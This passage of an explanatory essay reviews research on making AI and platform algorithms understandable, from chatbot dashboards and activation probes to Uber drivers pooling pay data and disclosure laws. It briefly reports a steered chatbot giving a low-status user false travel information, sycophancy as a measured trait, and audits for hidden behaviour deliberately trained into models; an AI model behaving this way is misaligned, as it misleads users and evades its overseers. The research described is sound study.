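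These results are better than those for Karvonen and colleagues' trained explanations, probably because describing a general policy on refusals is easier than finding the cause of one strange response. The auditor was again an AI system, and the requests fell into just ten categories. Still, if such training works more widely, a regulator could require it.

The regulator would have to choose whether to change the description or the system. Suppose a platform tells drivers that refusing a trip never affects their next offer, but its system lowers that offer. The platform could make its description accurate by admitting the penalty or by removing it. Either change would make the system easier to predict, but admitting the penalty would leave drivers' pay unchanged.

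### Seeing the chatbot's estimate of its user

Researchers can show people what is happening inside a system, as well as the explanations it produces. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed people a chatbot's estimate of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They used an open version of Llama because the method needs access to the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text.

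To read out the estimate of a user's age, for example, they added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last word. This gave them a list x of 5,120 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ is the list of weights. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a total of 2 gives about 88 percent. Chen and colleagues found the weights by training probes on invented conversations in which language models played different kinds of users. The probes were right at least 94 percent of the time on invented conversations not used in training.

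A probe could pick up information that the chatbot never uses. To test for this, Chen and colleagues pushed the activations in a chosen direction, such as towards "high socioeconomic status", and checked whether the answers changed to match. With their best probes, the answers did so for at least 93 percent of test questions. When they set the user's status to low and asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot wrongly claimed that there were no direct flights.

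Nineteen people then tried the dashboard while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Sixteen were students or researchers, and all had used chatbots before. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's estimates of age, gender and education averaged 78 percent accuracy. Over all turns, the estimates were more accurate for men (70.4 percent) than for women (58.6 percent).

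The controls let people see how the chatbot's estimate of them affected its answers. One participant had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he changed his status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Participants wanted to keep the display and the controls, even though several found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred.

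Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the dashboard made people better at predicting the chatbot. But a user who changes one setting and sees the chatbot shorten a trip has learned something about how it will treat other people. A driver could learn a good deal from a similar control that showed what the dispatch system would have offered her if it had expected her to refuse.

### Watching a model's state during a conversation

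Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, turned the display around, so that people saw estimates of the chatbot's own character. It covered six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). For each trait, Karny and colleagues averaged a model's activations over responses that showed the trait, did the same for responses that showed its opposite, and took the difference, v. If the model's current activations are a, the score for that trait is

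s = (a · v) / ‖v‖².

The score is high when the current activations point in the direction associated with the trait.

In the study, 246 Americans chatted with a small model for ten minutes without seeing its scores, then rated it on the six traits. Their ratings were far from the scores, and further off than the predictions they had made before chatting, from the model's written instructions alone. In a second session, a third of them again saw no scores, a third saw the scores at the start, and a third saw the scores change with every message.

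People with either display gave ratings about 0.36 standard deviations closer to the scores than people with no display. If errors follow a bell curve, the average person with a display was more accurate than about 64 percent of those without one. The changing display worked somewhat better than the fixed one. People with no display became more confident that they could predict the model, but their ratings did not become more accurate.

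However, Karny and colleagues judged people's ratings against the same kind of scores that the display showed. One participant ignored the display, read the chatbot's replies as very kind and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. Karny and colleagues counted this as a large error because the empathy score was negative throughout. But if the replies were kind, her rating may have been a better guide than the display to what the chatbot would write next. Karny and colleagues respond that people couldn't just copy an answer from the screen, because they had to combine readings from a whole conversation. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the display helps people predict behaviour. A better test would ask them to predict the chatbot's next reply.

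### Which inferences people accept

People may not want a system to know them well, even if it shows them everything it has inferred. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to export their chat histories, then used a language model to infer things about each person, such as their health, relationships and habits. The researchers made these inferences themselves, so the results show what a company could work out, not necessarily what OpenAI stores.

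The 18 participants rated 215 inferences and considered 77 percent of them accurate. They were more curious than upset, and their comfort averaged 4 out of 5, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising.

Participants thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences were of little use for the system to know. One person, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Others objected to mistakes. In one case the system had treated details from a pasted job advert as facts about the applicant, and in another it had treated a single request as a habit.

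Participants' comfort with an inference depended most on who would use it. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside apps used it to take actions for the person. One participant said he had chosen to trade some privacy for help with his emails. A driver whose platform infers when her rent is due has even less reason to be comfortable than these participants. The sample was small and made up of heavy AI users, so the averages may be too high.

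### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn concepts from a much stronger system. The best evidence is the AlphaZero chess experiment that Been Kim described in her talk, reported in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). Four top grandmasters took part, and all of them improved on positions that illustrated AlphaZero's concepts. With so few people, some of the improvement could be due to practice or luck.

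The concepts were directions among AlphaZero's activations, much like the probes in the chatbot dashboard. Chen and colleagues already knew they were looking for age or gender, so they could label examples, but nobody could label examples of ideas that no human had yet had. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version, compares the search to finding a needle in a haystack because there are so many possible directions.

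Another chess study suggests that a program's knowledge may be hardest to interpret where it contributes most to the program's skill. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different program that plays at grandmaster level. In its early layers, they could identify human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent. Those layers might still contain the human ideas in a form that is harder to read, but the result fits Kim's view that some machine knowledge lies outside human knowledge.

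Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because the grandmasters could check a new idea by playing it out and AlphaZero stayed the same while they studied. A dispatch system that retrains every week might have changed by the time drivers learned one of its concepts.

### What interpretability adds for a non-specialist

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside AI models, and its newer tools can describe a model's activations in words, which could help people who can't read code or mathematics. Karvonen and colleagues tested three of these tools by giving them to a strong AI observer and having it predict the effects of changing a prompt. With any of the tools, the observer was no more accurate than when it read only the conversation. The same was true of two other AI observers.

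The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked one tool's descriptions and found an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6 percent of the changes that mattered. In the code example, that would be like learning that the model had registered the name "max" and stated a range, but not that the name caused the mistake.

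The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find hidden behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In these audits, the hidden idea tends to stand out because nothing in the conversation mentions it. So the tools may be more useful to a specialist looking for planted behaviour than to a driver asking about her pay, though better versions could change that.

For now, a non-specialist can probably learn more by changing one thing and seeing what happens. Participants did this with the dashboard, and the automated investigator does it for $1 to $2 a case. A person can see that a trip got shorter or a mistake disappeared without understanding activations. But this requires running the system again with one detail changed, which a driver can't do with a live offer. A platform could let the driver's union test a copy of the pricing system on invented drivers who are identical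 except that one has refused more trips.

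## Whether insight has improved the position of managed people

A union could learn a good deal about how a platform sets pay by testing a copy of its pricing system on invented drivers, but its members might still earn what they earned before. To gain from insight, workers have to obtain data, interpret it, use it in bargaining and win better terms, and they can fail at any step. There is a long record of such attempts in ride-hailing, because Uber has managed drivers by algorithm for more than a decade.

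### What drivers worked out by themselves

*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) gives an early account of how much less Uber's drivers knew than the company did. Rosenblat and Stark followed five online driver forums for nine months, collected about 1,350 items and interviewed seven drivers. A driver had about 15 seconds to accept a trip and couldn't see where it went or what it paid. If she cancelled unprofitable trips, Uber could remove her from the app. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20 percent of the rest, so a driver got at most $3.20 before fuel on a minimum-fare trip, however far she had driven to the pick-up.

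Drivers used the forums to pool what they learned. Under surge pricing, Uber raised fares in areas of high demand and showed drivers a map of those areas. But the fare depended on where the passenger was, so a driver who went to a surge area could get a request from the cheaper area next door. Sometimes so many drivers arrived that the surge disappeared. Experienced drivers told new ones, "Don't chase the surge".

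That advice gave drivers insight into what would probably happen next time, and it presumably saved some of them fuel, but it gave them no say over fares. Using such knowledge too openly was also risky. After a passenger complained that a driver had cancelled a trip to wait for surge pricing, Uber warned the driver that more complaints could mean losing the account.

Two of the drivers Rosenblat and Stark interviewed show how far one person's knowledge could help. Larry, who drove near Austin, found that Uber had cut his pay for a trip by about half because the passenger said he had taken a bad route. He sent Uber dashcam footage of the passenger giving him directions turn by turn, and Uber paid him back. Jason, from Raleigh, noticed that Uber's commission for its larger-car service was 28 percent, compared with 20 percent before. He asked why, and Uber replied that he would make more money.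 Larry's proof concerned a single payment, which Uber could correct without changing any rule, whereas Jason understood the new commission but had nothing to bargain with to change it.

As Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge, people who post on forums may have had more trouble with Uber than other drivers. A driver on her own also can't tell whether a bad month came from bad luck or a change in the algorithm.

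### 258 drivers pool their records

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) combined the records of 258 UK Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, to request their data from Uber under data protection law. Getting platforms to respond often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

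Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. The files didn't link payments to trips, so the researchers, mostly computer scientists at Oxford, had to match the two by time. They also held a workshop where 15 drivers discussed what to measure. The drivers were particularly interested in trends in their monthly pay, and most also valued a graph of hourly pay that included waiting time. Uber pays drivers only from when they accept a trip until they drop the passenger off, but a British employment tribunal, backed by the Supreme Court in 2021, counted all the time they were logged in and available as work.

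The study mainly compares the periods before and after dynamic pricing, which Uber brought to London in February 2023 and to the rest of the UK by that summer. Before then, fares depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed 25 percent. Under dynamic pricing, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. Uber also stopped showing drivers the fare and banned them from asking passengers about it. One driver had asked and learned that a passenger paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32.

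| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour that Uber counts as work, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber keeps per hour of driving, before its other costs | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Most of the fall in hourly pay came from drivers spending more of their time waiting. Pay per hour logged in fell by 14 percent, but pay per hour that Uber counts as work fell by only 3 percent. These figures imply that Uber was paying for about 53 percent of drivers' logged-in time, down from 60 percent. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a trip than carrying passengers. Having more drivers waiting costs Uber very little and gets passengers a car sooner.

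Outcomes also varied between drivers. Of the 114 who worked throughout the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Those whose pay did not fall tended to accept a slightly larger share of the trips they were offered. The difference is small and could have several causes, but it does not suggest that a driver acting alone can raise her pay by refusing low offers.

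Uber's mean share stayed at 25 percent because it kept more than half of some fares but very little of others, and lost money on some trips. It also tended to take a larger share of expensive fares, which an average of percentages doesn't reflect. If Uber keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, the average is 25 percent, but Uber has kept £17 out of £50, or 34 percent. This helps explain why the amount it kept per hour of driving rose by 38 percent. Binns and colleagues adjusted pay for inflation but don't mention doing the same for that figure, so part of the rise may reflect higher prices.

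Binns and colleagues have weaker evidence that pay became less predictable. They trained a simple statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each, and used it to predict pay in another year. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than that. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. They conclude that what drivers had learned over the years may no longer help them.

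However, models trained on data from 2016 and 2017 scored 0.68 and 0.79 on 2023 data, which suggests that the old patterns had not stopped working. The collapse may partly come from changes in Uber's records, since the passenger-fare field apparently changed meaning in February 2022 and changed back a year later. A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on 2024 data. Anyone with recent, pooled records could therefore predict what a given trip would pay about as well as before, but not which trips a driver would get.

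Uber said that it did "not recognise the figures" and that some claims were "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It said that drivers see their potential earnings before accepting a trip, and that its average weekly share had been stable for several years. The study's mean of 25 percent supports Uber's claim about its share. The 258 drivers in the study are a small and possibly unusual sample of the roughly 100,000 in the UK. Dynamic pricing may not have caused the fall in pay, because drivers reported that many new drivers had joined at about the same time.

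The drivers in this case gained a better understanding of their pay, but Binns and colleagues report no change in anyone's terms. Around the end of 2024, Uber had begun showing drivers its average weekly share of fares, but still not its share of each fare. TaxiPoint reported that Worker Info Exchange used the findings to call for a ban on dynamic pay and for pay covering all working time. Uber didn't have to negotiate over either demand.

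### A campaign for a law in Colorado

Drivers in Colorado went further and bargained, though with legislators instead of Uber. In 2023 a drivers' union there failed to get a transparency bill passed. Some of its organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could quote internal data. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that researchers then built with the union so that it could collect its own data.

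FairFare estimates the take rate, the share of each fare that the platform keeps. The researchers first thought of putting a code in each car for passengers to scan and enter what they had paid. Drivers rejected this idea because they could lose their accounts if a passenger complained. The drivers instead let Argyle, a payroll-data company, collect their trip histories from Uber, including the passengers' fares.

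The union recruited 45 drivers, whose records covered 76,625 rides between 2017 and 2024. Uber's average take rate was 30 percent, which is probably a slight overestimate because Calacci and colleagues left out rides on which Uber lost money. On surge trips the most common take rate was about 39 percent, compared with 27 percent on other trips, so drivers got a smaller share of the fare when demand was highest.

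The data also showed that drivers had overestimated Uber's take rate. They guessed 55 percent on average, but it was 33 percent for those who answered. They thought 21 percent would be fair, so they still had a grievance, but a smaller one than they had believed. Organisers found extreme cases, such as rides where Uber took 80 percent or more, more useful than averages. When the figures didn't support their case, they looked for other data that did. That is normal in a campaign, but figures chosen to persuade a legislator may mislead drivers.

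Colorado's governor signed a bill on ride-hailing in June 2024. Since February 2025, ride-hailing companies in the state have had to show both the driver and the passenger what the passenger paid and what the driver received after each trip. They must also give drivers more information about a trip before the driver accepts it. The law doesn't set minimum pay or limit the share of fares that companies keep.

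How much FairFare contributed is hard to say. In Princeton CITP's *Building on Colorado's Success*, the research team writes that FairFare influenced the wording of the bill, but the later paper says that nobody can trace particular phrases to the data. Its evidence is a single 45-minute interview with two organisers, who wanted to keep working with the researchers and had hardly any criticism. The organisers' more modest claim, that the figures left them better prepared for negotiations, is believable.

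### Uber's answer to the law

Uber sued three weeks before the main provisions took effect, arguing that the state was violating the company's right to free speech. According to Colorado Politics' *Federal judge rejects Uber's challenge, lets rideshare disclosure law take effect* (2025), Uber's lawyer told the court that Colorado was making the company deliver the message "You take too much money". Uber also complained that the required figures left out context, such as its insurance costs, and the state replied that Uber was free to add it. The judge refused to block the law, partly because Uber had taken part in drafting it for over a year without raising the free-speech argument.

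The two sides settled in November 2025 without revealing the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025). The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment (2025) updated its guidance on the disclosures three days after Uber moved to drop the case, so the law evidently remained in force.

Meanwhile, Uber had also stopped letting Colorado passengers tip during a trip and withdrawn four benefits from drivers, including the option to work only in a chosen part of Denver and phone support from a person. Westword's *Uber Claims Transparency Law Complicates Rides and Takes Away Driver Perks* quotes a driver from the union who called this "strictly retaliation". Uber said the changes resulted from complying with the law, but didn't answer repeated questions about which parts required withdrawing the benefits. Lyft complied with hardly any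 disruption. Whatever Uber's reasons, it could withdraw benefits by updating an app, while drivers had needed two legislative sessions to win a disclosure.

The disclosure also comes too late to help a driver decide on a trip because, as Rostain points out in *The Untapped Potential of Rideshare Take Rate Disclosure Requirements*, drivers see the passenger's fare only after the ride. The driver in the trip example would find out about the 14 only after she had driven for 6. Rostain expects the law to help mainly by turning passengers into allies. A driver told legislators that a passenger had accused her of price-gouging over a $75 fare until she showed that she had received about a third of it. Since the law took effect, passengers can see the driver's share themselves. They may tip more or back the drivers' next campaign, but there is no good evidence yet that they do either.

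### Outcomes after a disclosure rule

A disclosure law can also fail before anybody has data, as New York City's law on hiring software shows. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares the rates at which the tool selects different groups. If it selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law doesn't require employers to act on a low ratio.

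For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do, so the other employers weren't necessarily breaking it. An applicant who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt or is ignoring the law.

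Enforcement didn't clear this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors who looked at the same companies found at least 17 possible violations. The agency relied largely on complaints but had received only two, and people can hardly complain about a tool if they don't know it rejected them.

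Economists have better evidence on pay, because they can compare wages before and after governments made pay more visible. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson, 2023) studied US state laws that protect workers who ask what their colleagues earn. Wages fell by about 2 percent. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson argue that employers bargain harder with everyone because they expect a raise for one worker to lead others to demand the same. Wages fell less in occupations where individuals had little bargaining power, for example because a union negotiated for them.

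Something similar could happen to drivers if visible pay led the platform in the trip example to make every driver the same offer. It would offer 9 for a trip worth 14, which is good for the low-cost drivers, but only 6 for a trip worth 11. Drivers who know one another's pay still need a way to stop the platform from choosing the lower offer.

### Who should hold the insight

A single driver knows her own case best and can use that knowledge to correct mistakes, as Larry did. An organisation that collects records from many drivers can find patterns that she can't see alone. By late 2024, more than 500 drivers across the US had given FairFare data on over 800,000 rides. But the organisation has to win drivers' trust, since trip records reveal where people were and when, and some drivers feared that Uber would punish them for taking part. It also depends on what the company chooses to record.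 When Uber changed its files in 2022, the Oxford researchers lost a year of data on take rates.

The union needs expert help even after it wins a law. When Colorado officials were writing the detailed rules, Samantha Dalal, one of FairFare's developers, advised them to keep the fare breakdown permanently available in each passenger's ride history. Few drivers would have time to follow a consultation on where an app should display fare information.

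Outside auditors are more useful when they work for the people affected. The auditors under Local Law 144 examine what the employer gives them and produce only a table of ratios. The Oxford researchers let drivers help choose the questions, so they measured unpaid waiting, which Uber's definition of work leaves out.

Regulators can get data without asking for volunteers. Under the Colorado law, companies must send data to the state twice a year. A regulator could also compare companies, which FairFare couldn't do because Lyft's records didn't include passengers' fares when researchers built the tool. Regulators can also punish companies, as the Dutch did when they fined Uber €825 million. The weakness of leaving everything to officials, as New York shows, is that they may not look very hard unless someone outside can check their work.

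Drivers could also delegate the task to an AI assistant. Simple versions already exist, such as the apps Mystro and Maxymo, which help drivers work out what a trip pays per mile or hour and filter out bad trips. A more capable assistant could study a driver's history, estimate how the platform would respond to a refusal and advise her within the 15 seconds she has to decide. This would address the gap in reasoning power as well as data. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues for AI agents that users control and that act only in their interests.

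The objection, which Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar take very seriously, is that a large company will probably run the assistant. To give good advice, the assistant would need information the platform would also like to have, such as the lowest pay the driver would accept and when her rent was due. She would understand the platform better but depend on another system that she couldn't see into. The company behind it could sell her data or steer her towards platforms that paid it a commission. FairFare's drivers faced a small version of this problem, because they had to trust Argyle with access to their accounts. Calacci and colleagues recognised that Argyle might resell the data, and they plan to replace Argyle.

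Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar want the public to have access to computing power and capable models that platforms don't own, along with rules that stop platforms from shutting rival agents out. A union could also run the assistant, since members can vote out its leaders, though they would still rely on whoever supplied the model. A shared assistant could also advise all drivers to hold out for 9, whereas ten thousand separate assistants might each advise their driver to take 6 before somebody else did.

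### Keeping an account and having somewhere else to go

Pooled records and expert help let drivers in Britain and Colorado understand their pay. To use that understanding against a platform, they also need to challenge its decisions without losing their work. New York City passed a law that generally bars ride-hailing companies from removing drivers without just cause and advance notice, and gives removed drivers a way to be reinstated. In July 2026 a federal judge granted Uber and Lyft preliminary injunctions in their challenge to the law. The judge found that the companies would probably succeed in showing that it "substantially impairs" their contracts with drivers, according to Mealey's *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft In Dispute Over New York Deactivation* (2026).

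Drivers also need to be able to refuse bad terms, and the company has to believe they will. In the Oxford workshop, drivers said they felt pressure to accept poor trips because they suspected the app punished refusals. They also thought newer drivers would take whatever they turned down. Knowing Uber's median share to the nearest percent doesn't make refusing safer or more effective.

Uber also made a credible threat to leave Colorado in 2025, when the legislature passed a safety bill for ride-hailing, and the governor vetoed the bill. According to The Colorado Sun (2026), legislators have since passed a similar bill. The newspaper also describes Drivers Cooperative Colorado, a driver-owned alternative that launched in 2024, has 1,500 drivers and guarantees them 80 percent of each fare. Uber's drivers kept roughly 70 percent in FairFare's sample. If the cooperative can attract enough passengers,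 a driver can turn down a bad offer from Uber without knowing how its algorithm works, and she can use the fare breakdown to see how much better she could do elsewhere.
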